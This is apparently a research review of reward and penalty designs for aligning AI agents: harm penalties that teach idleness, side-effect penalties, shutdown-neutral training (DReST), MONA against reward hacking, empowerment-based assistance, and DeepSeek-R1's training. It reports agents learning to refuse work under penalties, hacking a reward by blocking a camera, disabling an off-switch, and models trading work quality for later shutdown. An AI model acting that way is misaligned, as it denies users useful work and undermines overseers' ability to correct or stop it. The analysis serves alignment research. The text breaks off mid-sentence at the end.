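An assistant could learn the wrong behavior from a simulated human that doesn't act like a person. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions by five people and used them to train several simulated humans. They chose one that combined imitating the recordings with planning, and it built at about the same speed as real players. Assistants trained with simulated humans that only maximized reward did worst when paired with the other simulated humans.

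In the final test, 16 people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper, and with an expert human helper, in varying orders. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that after they broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero removed others that were wrong for the same reason.

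This is good evidence that an assistant can learn useful skills from a reward for serving a hidden goal, without a separate task reward to teach it to build first. But the evidence comes from a single environment with small houses, and the training relied on simulated people whose plans a program could read. Most human aims don't come with a plan that a program can compare with the result.

For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues propose writing down many tasks. For each one, one model would play a user who knows the task, and another would judge whether the assistant completed it. In programming, hidden tests could replace the judge. For other tasks, the reward would again depend on a judge that can make mistakes. The assistant would start from a pretrained model instead of random weights.

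## Experiments with penalties for harm and no task reward

The Minecraft assistant stopped building even though it would have earned more reward by building skilfully than by doing nothing. Some alignment signals don't reward skill at all. For example, a designer who wants an agent to avoid harm may list only the things it must not do and subtract points each time it does one of them.

### Why doing nothing wins

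Suppose an agent takes n actions per attempt, each action breaks a rule with probability q, and each violation costs λ points. The expected returns are

acting: −λqn

doing nothing: 0.

An agent that takes 20 actions, each with a 10% chance of a violation and a 1-point penalty per violation, loses 2 points on average. If it cut its violation rate to one in a thousand, it would still lose 0.02 points on average, so it could improve its score by not acting.

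An untrained agent breaks rules in only some of its attempts, so the penalty varies between attempts, and the agent learns from it quickly. If the agent acts with probability p and loses 1 point on average when it acts, the gradient for the one-weight policy is −p(1 − p). The push towards not acting is therefore strongest when p = 0.5.

The penalty's push toward inaction weakens as the agent acts less, and a push toward acting would weaken too. Reducing the probability of acting, p, from 0.5 to 0.01 takes 108 units of training time. If the designer then adds a task reward that makes acting worth +1 on average, raising p back to 0.5 takes another 108 units.

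A penalty leads to inaction only if the agent can avoid it by not acting. A reward of −1 for failing and 0 for succeeding teaches the same behavior as 0 for failing and 1 for succeeding, because an agent that does nothing still fails and gets the −1.

Adding a task reward doesn't always prevent idleness. If an agent succeeds with probability s and success earns 1 point, acting is worth s − λqn on average, where n is the number of actions, q is the chance that each one breaks a rule, and λ is the penalty per violation. Suppose a task takes ten actions and the penalty is 0.1. A beginner that succeeds 1% of the time and breaks a rule with 10% of its actions averages −0.09, so it would score higher by doing nothing. An expert that succeeds 90% of the time and breaks a rule with 1% of its actions averages +0.89, so it does better by acting. The beginner may therefore learn to stay idle and never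 become an expert.

### A penalty that removed a skill

Li and Shi trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open language model, to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. They tested five training signals, with three runs for each. One signal was a pure penalty, which subtracted points for every step that produced an error and gave no reward. The model's success rate fell to essentially zero in all three runs with that signal.

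That penalty was for mistakes in the proof, not for harm. It was at least related to skill, since a model that kept trying and made fewer errors would have been a better prover. But the model could also avoid errors by not attempting proofs, and it learned to do that instead.

Three of the other signals contained no penalty, and success stayed well above zero in every run that used them. One of these was very crude and gave credit for any valid step, useful or not. The fifth signal combined the penalty with credit for progress, and two of its runs collapsed while the third reached perfect success. Results varied so much at this model size that Li and Shi draw conclusions only from the overall pattern.

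The experiment was also a fairly easy test for the penalty, because the model already knew some mathematics. The penalty only had to preserve that skill, whereas a bootstrapping signal has to create one.

### Penalties alongside a task reward

Li and Shi's own method, RLVP, keeps the outcome reward and adds a second channel that scores the agent's conduct. A simple program checks each action against a list of rules. It subtracts points from the words that produced an action if the action breaks a rule, and adds points if the action meets an obligation, such as reading a file before changing it. The method normalizes the two channels separately before combining them, so that neither dominates.

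Attaching the penalty to particular words matters because an attempt can contain dozens of good actions and one bad one. A penalty on the whole attempt would make the good actions less likely too.

The experiments used simulated system administration and customer service tasks, with models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Agents trained only on task outcomes solved the tasks but broke a rule in nearly every attempt. With the second channel, violations fell to almost zero, success remained high, and the agents took about as many actions as before.

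A harder test used TerminalBench, in which an agent runs commands on a computer and can do real damage, such as deleting a database. The figures are averages over five runs of a 4-billion-parameter model.

| | Outcome and penalty | Outcome only |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per attempt | 0.66 | 3.71 |
| Share of tasks completed | 9.7% | 12.2% |
| Productive actions per attempt | about 13 | about 4 |

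The agent with the penalty clearly wasn't idle. But both agents failed about nine tasks in ten, and the difference in their success rates was well within the variation between runs. Li and Shi acknowledge that the result therefore can't show whether a capable agent would have to give up some success to cause less damage.

In another test, an 8-billion-parameter model tried to fix software bugs that were far too hard for it. Training on the outcome alone changed nothing. With the conduct channel, productive actions rose from about 1.5 per attempt to 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in another, and the model repeated fewer failed commands. The channel gave credit for running tests and making edits, which directly produced some of the increase in productive actions. The model learned better working habits but not the skill to fix the bugs, and it still fixed essentially none.

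### Four rules for designing a penalty

Li and Shi draw four rules from these experiments:

1. Penalize specific bad actions that a program can detect. A penalty for every unproductive step is a mistake, because an agent can avoid it by taking no steps.
2. Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act.
3. Pair each penalty with credit for the correct alternative, so that the agent has something to move towards.
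4. Make sure the agent sometimes behaves correctly early in training, and choose a target that it can't easily fake.

For the fourth rule, they add a few scripted demonstrations of correct behaviour, a step they call seeding. They show why this is needed with a task in which the agent must write to a protected file, but must first read a second file listing the access rules and then request permission. If it skips either step, the computer reports success but writes nothing. The untrained model never read the access file, even when the prompt told it to, so it never received the reward for doing so. Models trained with rewards alone never succeeded, while a model given one demonstration succeeded on every new example.

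Training an agent with rules does not guarantee that it will succeed at its task. Li and Shi added general rules, such as confirming before making a change, when training an agent on a simulated airline help desk. The agent soon stopped making risky changes altogether. Training on the outcome alone raised the average reward from 0.09 to 0.50. With rules taken from the airline's actual policies, the agent kept making such changes, but its average reward reached only 0.35.

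Li and Shi explain that the general rules were unrelated to what earned the reward. This explanation fits poorly with their main claim, since a ban on calls outside business hours is also unrelated to settling a bill. The airline agent's starting success rate may explain more. At 0.09, the agent had little reward to lose by giving up, like the beginner in the calculation above.

Mistaken penalties are another danger. In a customer-service test, Li and Shi replaced the rule-checking program with the model's own judgement of whether it had broken a rule. The model flagged every violation, but about 6% of its flags were false. Agents trained on these judgements never completed the task. Agents trained on the program's exact penalties had an average success rate of 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.47, which is what three runs would give if one always succeeded and two always failed.

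Li works for Pine AI, which sells an assistant that makes phone calls and handles customer service for its users. The company would benefit if penalties made such agents safe to deploy. Li and Shi did not test the method on live calls.

### Penalties that pile up

A language model usually has to write something, so it can't always do nothing. In *RLNVR*, Krishnan and Evans (2025) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, to write social media posts about news articles. The model got a higher reward for posts that resembled successful ones on Bluesky. It lost points for copying the prompt, repeating itself, writing similar posts each time or leaving the answer empty.

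A single post could incur several of these penalties at once. The model became more and more cautious, first repeating the prompt and then repeating the instructions it saw before every task. Since an empty answer lost points, repeating familiar text was perhaps the closest the model could get to saying nothing.

Their penalty figures are not quite consistent. They say that the harmful penalties added up to as much as −0.85, against typical rewards of 0.1 to 0.8, but the penalties they list can add up to −1.0. They then say they fixed the problem by reducing the maximum from −2.8 to −0.85, which is the same total they had described as harmful. They most likely listed the reduced penalties by mistake, since the same values appear elsewhere as the settings of their training system. Even the reduced total breaks their own rule that penalties should not exceed half of a typical reward.

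The report describes a problem during development and includes no controlled comparison, so it can't establish that the penalties caused the echoing. In an earlier run, the model had already settled on writing only the article's title and link. All eight answers in each group became identical, which left every advantage at zero. Krishnan and Evans suggest that the model moved toward this state because it was safe, but a zero advantage only stops the reward from moving the policy away. It isn't a reward, so it can't attract the policy to that state.

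A small penalty can have the opposite effect. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) compares two language-model agents trained to search for objects. Their training settings were identical except that one also received a penalty worth 1/40 of the reward for success. After 100 training steps, the penalized agent repeated itself less and had explored considerably more. One success outweighs dozens of penalties of that size, so an agent loses little by trying something new.

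### Penalties for side effects

Listing every harmful action is impossible in most settings, so researchers have also tried to penalize side effects in general. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), which penalizes an action for changing what the agent could achieve afterwards. The theory is that breaking a vase, for example, interferes with every goal that involves vases.

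The designer picks some auxiliary goals, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the reward the agent could still earn on goal i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The agent trains on

R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where R is the ordinary task reward. Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, worth 6 and 4 if the agent waits. If pushing a crate into a corner would leave them worth 6 and 1, the change is 3 out of 10 and the penalty is 0.3λ. Waiting changes nothing, so it costs nothing.

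The agent's only incentive to act comes from the task reward R, so without it, waiting is always among the best actions. The reward also has to be large enough to outweigh the penalty. In the small gridworlds, reaching the goal earned 1 point and ended the game, after which the agent could achieve nothing else. Ending the game therefore incurred the full penalty of λ, which left a reward of 1 − λ. At the usual setting of λ = 0.67, the goal was still worth 0.33. When λ was above 1, the agent never went to the goal.

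*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) is a larger test built from Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked squares or removing red cells. Wainwright and Eckersley measured how much the agent disturbed fragile green patterns nearby, which do not count towards its reward.

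They also trained agents with a penalty of λ for each cell that differed from its starting state. The table shows the share of the task completed and the damage to green patterns as a fraction of the possible damage.

| Penalty λ | Building on a still board: task | Damage | Removing cells amid random growth: task | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48% | 0.35 | 76% | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 48% | 0.33 | 70% | 0.23 |
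| 1.0 | 42% | 0.21 | 29% | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 26% | 0.13 | 1% | 0.01 |

On the still board, a moderate penalty reduced damage by 40% and slightly lowered performance. When there was random growth, the agent became safe mainly by no longer doing the task.

In a third test, the agent only had to reach an exit. A penalty of 0.2 cut its success rate from 64% to 3.4%, while average damage rose from 0.62 to 0.75. The boards changed by themselves, and the penalty counted every natural change against the agent, adding noise that overwhelmed the task reward.

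Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, trained an AUP agent on SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal that the agent derived from a period of random exploration. With their usual settings, the agent earned 98% as much reward as an agent without a penalty and caused just over half as many side effects. On levels with random growth, it earned 11% more reward than the agent without a penalty and caused 61% fewer side effects.

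They argue that safety does not have to reduce performance, because trained policies are rarely the best possible ones and a penalty may happen to guide learning, much like a shaped reward. However, the AUP agent did earn less reward on levels crowded with green patterns. They also raised the penalty slowly during training, which would have given the agent time to learn the task first. When they raised the penalty's weight far enough, the agent stopped moving entirely.

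### Adjusting the penalty as the agent acts

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) turned this tendency into a safety guarantee. In its method, one language model scores each available action's usefulness U, and several weaker models score the action for problems. The penalty Δ measures how far those scores differ from the scores of a cautious default action. The system picks the action with the highest U − λΔ.

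The system provably always picks the default when λ, the weight on the penalty, is above some finite value. Suppose an action has a usefulness of 8, the default has 3, and the action's penalty is 10. The action's advantage over the default is 5, so the system rejects it once λ reaches 5/10, or 0.5. The largest ratio of advantage to penalty, over all situations and actions, is the value of λ at which the system stops doing anything but the default.

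A fixed λ has to suit every situation, so they adjust it after each step:

new λ = old λ + η(loss − α),

where α is the rate of violations the designer will tolerate and η sets the speed of adjustment. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.1, a violation with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09 and each clean step lowers it by 0.01. Nine clean steps therefore cancel one violation.

The experiments used text adventure games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that labels unethical choices. In *Pendragon Rising*, an unrestricted agent earned 435 points and committed violations at 30% of steps. Always taking the default earned 250 points with no violations. With a target violation rate of 10%, an agent using the method earned 332 points with violations at 8.2% of steps. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, a 15% target reduced violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with no measurable loss of reward.

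The default earned as much as it did because it was the available choice with the fewest violations, rather than inaction, so the story always moved forward. The models were also competent before the experiment and did no further training, so these figures measure how much reward a skilled agent loses by being cautious. An agent that still has to learn the game could lose much more.

### When inaction is the right answer

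Some of these idle agents were behaving correctly. In one of Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, the agent could reach its goal only by disabling its own off-switch, and the best outcome was for it to be switched off with the task unfinished. Similarly, a phone agent that has no permitted way to reach a customer at midnight should wait until morning.

But waiting is safe only where no harm results if the agent doesn't act. Wainwright and Eckersley point out that a driver who compares every action with doing nothing might conclude that letting go of the steering wheel is the least disruptive choice. A designer who assigns no penalty to inaction is assuming that nobody depends on the agent.

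A stronger defence of penalties is that "do no harm" is a constraint rather than the whole goal, and the designer should ask for the most useful policy that satisfies it. Gallego (2026) used this setup in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*. Language models planned routes through small gridworlds, saw the task reward and received an unexplained warning whenever an action was dangerous. After each round, they wrote themselves a new set of rules. In one world, the direct route pushed a box irreversibly into a corner and earned 45 points, while a safe detour earned 43. The models usually found the detour within one or two rounds. Models that saw only the reward kept taking the direct route.

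These models remained active because their instructions gave them a target to reach and they could already plan a route. The warnings only had to rule out some of the routes. This supports the view that the problem is using a constraint as a goal, but it also means that the skill has to come from something other than the constraint.

Stating the constraint separately also doesn't solve the problem for an agent that hasn't yet learned the task. Overman and Bayati's rule lowers the penalty while the agent is idle, so their system eventually starts acting again. This works because the system scores every available action at each step, including those it has not been taking. A policy-gradient learner learns only from the actions it takes. If training has reduced its chance of acting to one in ten thousand, it will almost never make the attempts it needs to learn the task, even after the penalty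 has fallen to zero.

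## Experiments that join an alignment objective to a task

It is hard to get an idle agent acting again, so it makes sense to train the alignment objective and the skill together from the start. Researchers have tried this with indifference to shutdown, an overseer's approval, and *human empowerment*, meaning how much a person's actions can affect what happens next. These objectives differ greatly in how much they teach by themselves and in what it takes to teach the rest.

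### Indifference to shutdown

An agent that can earn more by running for longer has a reason to resist shutdown. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tried to remove this incentive through training in small gridworlds. In one, the agent has two moves before the game ends, enough to reach a coin worth 2. If it steps on a button, it gets one more move and can reach a coin worth 4 instead. An agent that learns only from the value of the coins should press the button every time. Cullen and colleagues wanted an agent that presses it half the time and takes the best coin it can reach in either case. They reason that an agent with no preference between short and long games will not give anything up to make the game longer.

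Their measures of neutrality and usefulness are

neutrality = −Σ P(l) · log₂ P(l)

usefulness = Σ P(l) · E(C | l) / max E(C | l).

Here P(l) is the probability that the policy produces a game of length l, and C is the total value of the coins it collects. The maximum is the highest average total that any policy could collect in a game of that length. With two possible lengths, neutrality ranges from 0 for an agent that always chooses the same length to 1 for an agent that chooses each half the time. An agent that presses the button 90% of the time scores 0.47.

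Three policies for the gridworld with two coins show how far the measures can come apart.

| Policy | Neutrality | Usefulness | Average coin value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses half the time, collects nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always presses, takes the 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Presses half the time, takes the best coin | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Cullen and colleagues train on a reward called DReST, short for "discounted reward for same-length trajectories". The agent plays the same gridworld 32 times and can't remember the earlier games. In game i, a coin worth c earns

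r = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m,

where λ is 0.9, a is the number of earlier games in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most it could collect in a game of that length. Everything else earns 0.

The fraction c/m gives the two coins equal value, since 2/2 and 4/4 are both 1. The other factor rewards the agent for varying the length of its games. If the first game was short, the best coin in a second short game earns 0.95, while the best coin in a long game earns 1.05. After four short games, those rewards are 0.81 and 1.23. An agent that can't remember its earlier games can't deliberately alternate between short and long ones, so it does best by choosing the length at random. Earlier work on DReST proved that any policy with the highest expected reward is both perfectly neutral and perfectly useful.

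Like the shaping theorem, that result describes the best policy, not how quickly an agent will find it. Because the variety factor multiplies the coin reward, it has no effect in a game where the agent collects nothing. In the second game, switching lengths earns an agent about 0.105 more than repeating itself if it always takes the best coin, but only about 0.001 more on average if it gets the coin 1% of the time. The agent therefore has to learn from the coin reward before the alignment part makes a noticeable difference.

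Multiplying also prevents a clumsy agent from improving its score by giving up, which subtracting a penalty could allow. The factor is always positive, so for any given length of game, collecting a coin earns more than collecting nothing.

Because the reward was sparse, Cullen and colleagues included all their 3 × 3 gridworlds in the training set, along with larger ones of up to 5 × 5, as a curriculum to make the first coins easier to find. The agents rewarded for coin values alone were trained on the same gridworlds, so comparing the two kinds of agent doesn't show how much the small gridworlds helped.

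### More useful on new gridworlds

They trained agents with PPO and with A2C, another standard policy-gradient method, for 100 million steps. The table gives averages over five runs on gridworlds the agents had not seen.

| Training | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, coin values only | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, coin values only | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

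An agent that chose one length 79% of the time and the other 21% would have a neutrality of 0.75, so the agents clearly mixed the two lengths, though far from evenly. They were also 11% and 17% more useful than the agents trained on coin values alone. They learned about as quickly, even though playing each gridworld 32 times meant they saw fewer different gridworlds in the same number of steps.

The benefit appeared only on new gridworlds. On the training set, the agents trained on coin values were more useful. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random keeps an agent from learning quirks specific to the training gridworlds.

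That may be right, but the two rewards also differ in other ways. DReST divides each coin's value by the most the agent could collect in a game of that length, which could change what an agent learns even without the variety factor. The measure of usefulness may also favour DReST agents. An agent trained on coin values almost always picks one length in each gridworld. If it usually picks the longer length, the agent has to reach both the button and a coin, while a DReST agent gets part of its score from shorter and perhaps easier games.

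*Revisiting the shutdown problem* points out that this measure of performance is relative to the length of the game. In the gridworld with two coins, a perfect DReST agent collects 3 points on average and an agent that always presses the button collects 4, a loss of 25%. Cullen and colleagues chose the relative measure because an agent that collects as much as possible has to prefer the longer game, the preference they want to remove. A company that runs such an agent might still consider the lower total a drawback.

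### Language models that were already useful

In October 2026 the researchers revised their experiments with language models after finding that the order of the options had affected some earlier results. They trained four open models of 8 to 20 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. A model might have to choose between shutting down after 50,000 steps with an analysis that scores 5 and shutting down after 100,000 steps with one that scores 9. Most questions also offered a lower-scoring analysis at each length.

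On new kinds of task, the models' neutrality rose from 0.03–0.23 before training to 0.65–0.88 after it. The researchers also tested whether the models would accept lower-quality work to make a later shutdown more likely. Qwen3-14B still did so in 68% of its answers after DReST training, compared with 87% after training on the task score alone.

All four models had a usefulness of at least 0.993 before training, so they can't show whether DReST builds skill. They show what the alignment part of the reward can teach a model that already has the skill. If every answer picks the better analysis, c/m is always 1, and all the variance in the reward comes from the choice of length.

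A model's choices still have to vary a little at the start. If all 32 answers to a question had the same length and the better analysis, they would all earn the same reward. Gemma 4 12B came close to this, with a starting neutrality of 0.027, but still reached 0.759. Training sampled about 65,000 answers from each model, so a few exceptions were probably enough for it to start learning.

### An overseer who looks ahead

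Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, deal with *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way that its designers would not want. Some hacks take several steps to set up. Their method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", keeps training from rewarding an agent for such plans and leaves the looking ahead to an overseer. In state s, the agent learns to choose the action a that maximizes

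r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. Future rewards don't count, so the agent gains nothing by preparing a trick unless the overseer approves of the preparation.

One test, Camera Dropbox, uses a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes and a hole in the corner. The agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into the hole and loses 0.01 points for each step. A camera points at the hole, and the game ends when it detects a box going in, so the agent should score only once. But if the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can then push both boxes into the hole.

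Farquhar and colleagues trained most of these agents by value iteration and varied the number of times it passed values back from each state to its neighbours, which they call the *optimization horizon*. A horizon of 1 is their own method, and a horizon of 50, the maximum length of a game, is ordinary training. These agents never have to find a reward by chance, so if they fail, the cause is the horizon or the approval.

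With a horizon of 1 and no approval, the agent can take the reward for a box into account only when its next move will push the box in. Everywhere else, every move carries the same 0.01 penalty, so the agent has no reason to go towards a box. Restricting the horizon to 1 prevents the hack, but it also removes most of what the agent could have learned from the task reward. The experiments confirmed that agents without approval need a longer horizon to solve the task at all.

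### Three kinds of behaviour

Approval provides the missing guidance. Farquhar and colleagues defined the reward they wanted, +1 for the first box and −1 for any other, and computed the best policy for it. The approval for an action is the value, under that policy, of the state the action leads to. If the policy would need five more steps to finish, the state is worth 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, and a state one step closer is worth 0.96. The agent only has to pick the neighbouring state with the highest value. Potential-based rewards cancel out along a path, but this approval keeps its full effect because an agent with a horizon of 1 counts no later rewards.

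To imitate a less reliable overseer, they added random noise to these values and plotted the agents' behaviour for each horizon. The plots have three regions:

- *Failure.* If the horizon is too short for the quality of the approval, the agent doesn't solve the task.
- *Intended behaviour.* With accurate approval, even a horizon of 1 is enough for the agent to push in one box and stop. The noisier the approval, the longer the horizon has to be.
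- *Reward hacking.* If the horizon is long enough, the agent learns to block the camera.

Even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without hacking. This tolerance for noise is greater than one might expect, because neighbouring states often differ in value by only 0.01, and one test used noise with a standard deviation of 0.9. A longer horizon helps because the agent can then rely partly on the real reward for the box.

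A horizon can be long enough for the agent to learn the task but too short for it to learn the hack, because the hack takes more steps than the intended solution. When Farquhar and colleagues changed the boxes so that it took two or three boxes to block the camera, longer horizons became safe. Someone training a real system would not know how many steps the worst hack takes, and would have to choose a horizon based on a low estimate.

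### Where the overseer's skill comes from

The approval in these tests came from a policy that could already do the task perfectly. Farquhar and colleagues prove that with ideal approval, their method finds the best policy for the reward behind that approval, and that if the approval comes from an expert policy's value function, the trained agent will do at least as well as the expert. These guarantees are useful to someone who has a competent overseer, but they don't show that the method can produce competence without one.

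However, an overseer may not need to be able to do the whole task. Farquhar and colleagues expect that judging whether a step looks helpful will often be enough, since evaluating a plan is usually easier than producing one. The Camera Dropbox experiment doesn't test this, because its values come from a program that has solved the game.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced perfect approval with a learned signal. He used two simple classifiers, one predicting the intended behaviour and the other predicting hacking, and took the difference between their predictions as the approval. His best agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of attempts. In the final results he gives for comparison, the original neural-network agents, trained with PPO, behaved as intended in 99.9% of attempts with perfect approval. With ordinary training, they did so in 7.7%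 and hacked in 91.5%.

That agent trained for 1,536 steps, or about 31 full-length games, while the original agents trained for about a million steps. Most of the results come from single runs. This is therefore not good evidence that imperfect approval lowers performance. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack.

In another test, Farquhar and colleagues started with a PPO agent that always blocked the camera, so it could already push boxes. Their method taught it the intended behaviour but took about as many steps as training an agent from scratch, so the existing skill gave no obvious head start in this test.

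### Helping without knowing the goal

An assistant that tries to work out what a person wants may guess wrong and get in the way. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed that it should instead increase the person's ability to reach whatever goal they have. They define a person's empowerment in state s as

E(s) = max I(A; S_T | s),

where A is a series of T actions, S_T is the state after them, and I is *mutual information*, which measures how much the actions reveal about where things end up. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. If nothing happens at random, this is the logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach. Someone who can't move or change anything can reach one state, for an empowerment of log₂ 1 = 0. If they could reach four, it would be log₂ 4 = 2.

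Du and colleagues tested the idea in a gridworld where heavy blocks trap a simulated person who is trying to reach a particular square. The assistant can move the blocks but doesn't know which square is the goal. They compared this assistant with others that knew the goal or tried to infer it from the person's movements. The table shows how often the person reached the goal in 100 trials and the average number of steps in the successful ones.

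| Assistant | Person in corner | Steps | Person in centre | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% | 4.1 | 100% | 1.9 |
| Infers it from two candidates | 100% | 4.4 | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers it from all squares | 90% | 4.4 | 50% | 2.3 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 5.2 | 100% | 4.8 |

In the failed trials, the assistant had put a block on the square the person wanted. The person then waited next to it, which gave the assistant no new information, so neither could make progress. The empowerment assistant never caused this problem, but it was slower because it cleared the way in general rather than towards the goal.

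Counting reachable states soon becomes impractical as a world grows. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) estimates a similar quantity with neural networks. One network predicts future states using the person's current action, and another predicts them without it. The assistant's reward is an estimate of

log [P(future state | situation, person's action) / P(future state | situation)].

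If the person's action raises the probability of what happens later from 0.1 to 0.5, the reward is log 5, or about 1.6. If the action doesn't change that probability, the reward is log 1, or 0. The assistant starts with random weights and maximizes the total of these rewards over time.

The researchers tested it in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. The assistant never received the game's score. The table shows the scores for three kitchens.

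| Kitchen | 2024 method | Inferred reward | Earlier empowerment estimate | Random helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method beat a random helper by 21% to 40%. So an alignment objective taught a beginner to help without a task reward or demonstrations of how to assist.

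### Why empowerment gives an early signal

An assistant can affect a person's empowerment before it has learned to do any task. In a cramped kitchen, even a random helper sometimes blocks the person and sometimes steps aside, and the person's actions have more effect when the way is clear. The reward therefore differs between rollouts from the start, whereas the DReST reward stays at zero until the agent finds a coin. The prediction networks are inaccurate at first, but like other auxiliary predictions, they can learn from every step, even if no one finishes a dish.

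The assistant also has less incentive to do nothing than it would under a penalty for side effects, which it could avoid by waiting. If a block is trapping someone, an assistant that waits leaves their empowerment low. The assistant also doesn't have to guess the person's goal, so it doesn't lose points for wrong guesses the way the Minecraft assistant did.

Much of the skill, however, came from the simulated cook, which had already learned the game by imitation. The assistant only had to increase the effect of the cook's actions. In Coordination Ring, the assistant learned to wait until the cook had put an onion in an empty pot and then add another, even though a different pot was nearly full and finishing that dish might have been quicker.

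The 2024 measure also uses the person's actual behaviour. If someone always did the same thing in the same situation, their action would add no information about the future, so their measured empowerment would be zero however capable they were.

More options aren't always what a person wants, either. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family that decides to have a child. They will have fewer choices of where to go on holiday, but nobody would want an assistant to talk them out of it. The paper proves that, over a long enough period, high empowerment guarantees the person a certain amount of reward. But the guarantee is for an average over all possible goals, spread evenly over everything that could happen, and the person may have only one of those goals.

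### Comparing the costs

DReST's effect on usefulness and learning speed is the easiest to measure, because agents with and without it trained for the same number of steps on the same gridworlds. The DReST agents were more useful and learned at about the same speed. But DReST also needs m, the most the agent could collect in a game of each length. Calculating m in a large environment could take a huge amount of compute, though Cullen and colleagues argue that a rough estimate is enough to make the agent's choice somewhat random.

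Whether training with an overseer's approval lowers performance depends on which reward one counts. Ignoring the small penalty for each step, hacking in Camera Dropbox earns 2 points under the reward the agent receives, and the intended behaviour earns 1, so the safer agent gives up half. Under the reward its designers wanted, hacking earns 1 − 1 = 0, so the safer agent does better by a point. The larger drawback is probably that someone has to provide approval for individual steps without waiting to see how things turn out. Farquhar and colleagues also expect their method to miss excellent strategies that no overseer would recognise as good in advance. They don't recommend it for today's systems, whose risks they consider limited.

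In the gridworld with blocks, simulated people whose assistant increased their empowerment took 28% more steps from the corner than those whose assistant knew the goal, and about two and a half times as many from the centre. The Overcooked experiments don't include an assistant trained on the game's score, so they can't show how much performance the assistant lost by training without it. The method requires the assistant to have access to the person's actions and to learn by trial and error alongside them, and it was tested only with simulated people.

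These drawbacks may change as the worlds grow. Du and colleagues used a faster estimate of empowerment, based on how much the results of random actions vary. With it, the person reached the goal in 99% to 100% of trials in their small gridworld. In the 2024 tests with two blocks, this estimate did about as well as the new method and learned faster, but with more blocks it did worse than an assistant that moved at random.

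## Records of how large models are trained, and what task reward leaves behind

Most of the agents in those experiments started with random weights and trained on a single reward. Developers train large language models in stages, each with its own kind of signal. These signals usually include text for pretraining, demonstrations of good answers, a task reward for problems with checkable answers, and a reward based on preferences or written principles. Some developers report the order of the stages and how the model's scores changed after each one.

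### A model trained on task reward alone

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually detailed record of how R1-Zero was trained. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without demonstrations, starting directly from V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model it had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format. A program checked accuracy by comparing the model's answer with a known one or by running its code on tests. The format reward was mainly for putting the reasoning between a pair of tags. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the training algorithm, GRPO, compared them.

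Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME 2024 maths competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Even at the start, the reward varied within many groups of answers to the same question. If the model had a 15.6% chance on every question, about 93% of its groups of 16 answers would contain both right and wrong ones. Real questions vary in difficulty, so the true share was probably lower. Guo and colleagues say that V3-Base, the model R1-Zero started from, had seen a lot of maths and code, and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, so pretraining had already given it the ability to get some answers right.

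Guo and colleagues' earlier attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters failed. As the models' answers got longer, they became repetitive, and AIME scores hardly improved. Guo and colleagues conclude that this kind of training needs a large base model. However, they also trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in maths, for about 10,000 updates. It reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for its ordinary instruction-following version. What a model learned in pretraining may therefore matter as much as its size.

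Smaller models also learned more from good demonstrations than from the reward. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and 72.6% when it was instead trained to imitate solutions from the finished R1.

R1-Zero was good at maths but awkward to use. It mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and it scored 46.6% on IF-Eval, which tests how well a model follows instructions about format, compared with 58.6% for V3-Base. Training rewarded only correct answers in one fixed format, so it did nothing to preserve the model's ability to follow other instructions.

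### Where preferences came in

DeepSeek trained R1, the model it meant people to use, in four stages after pretraining:

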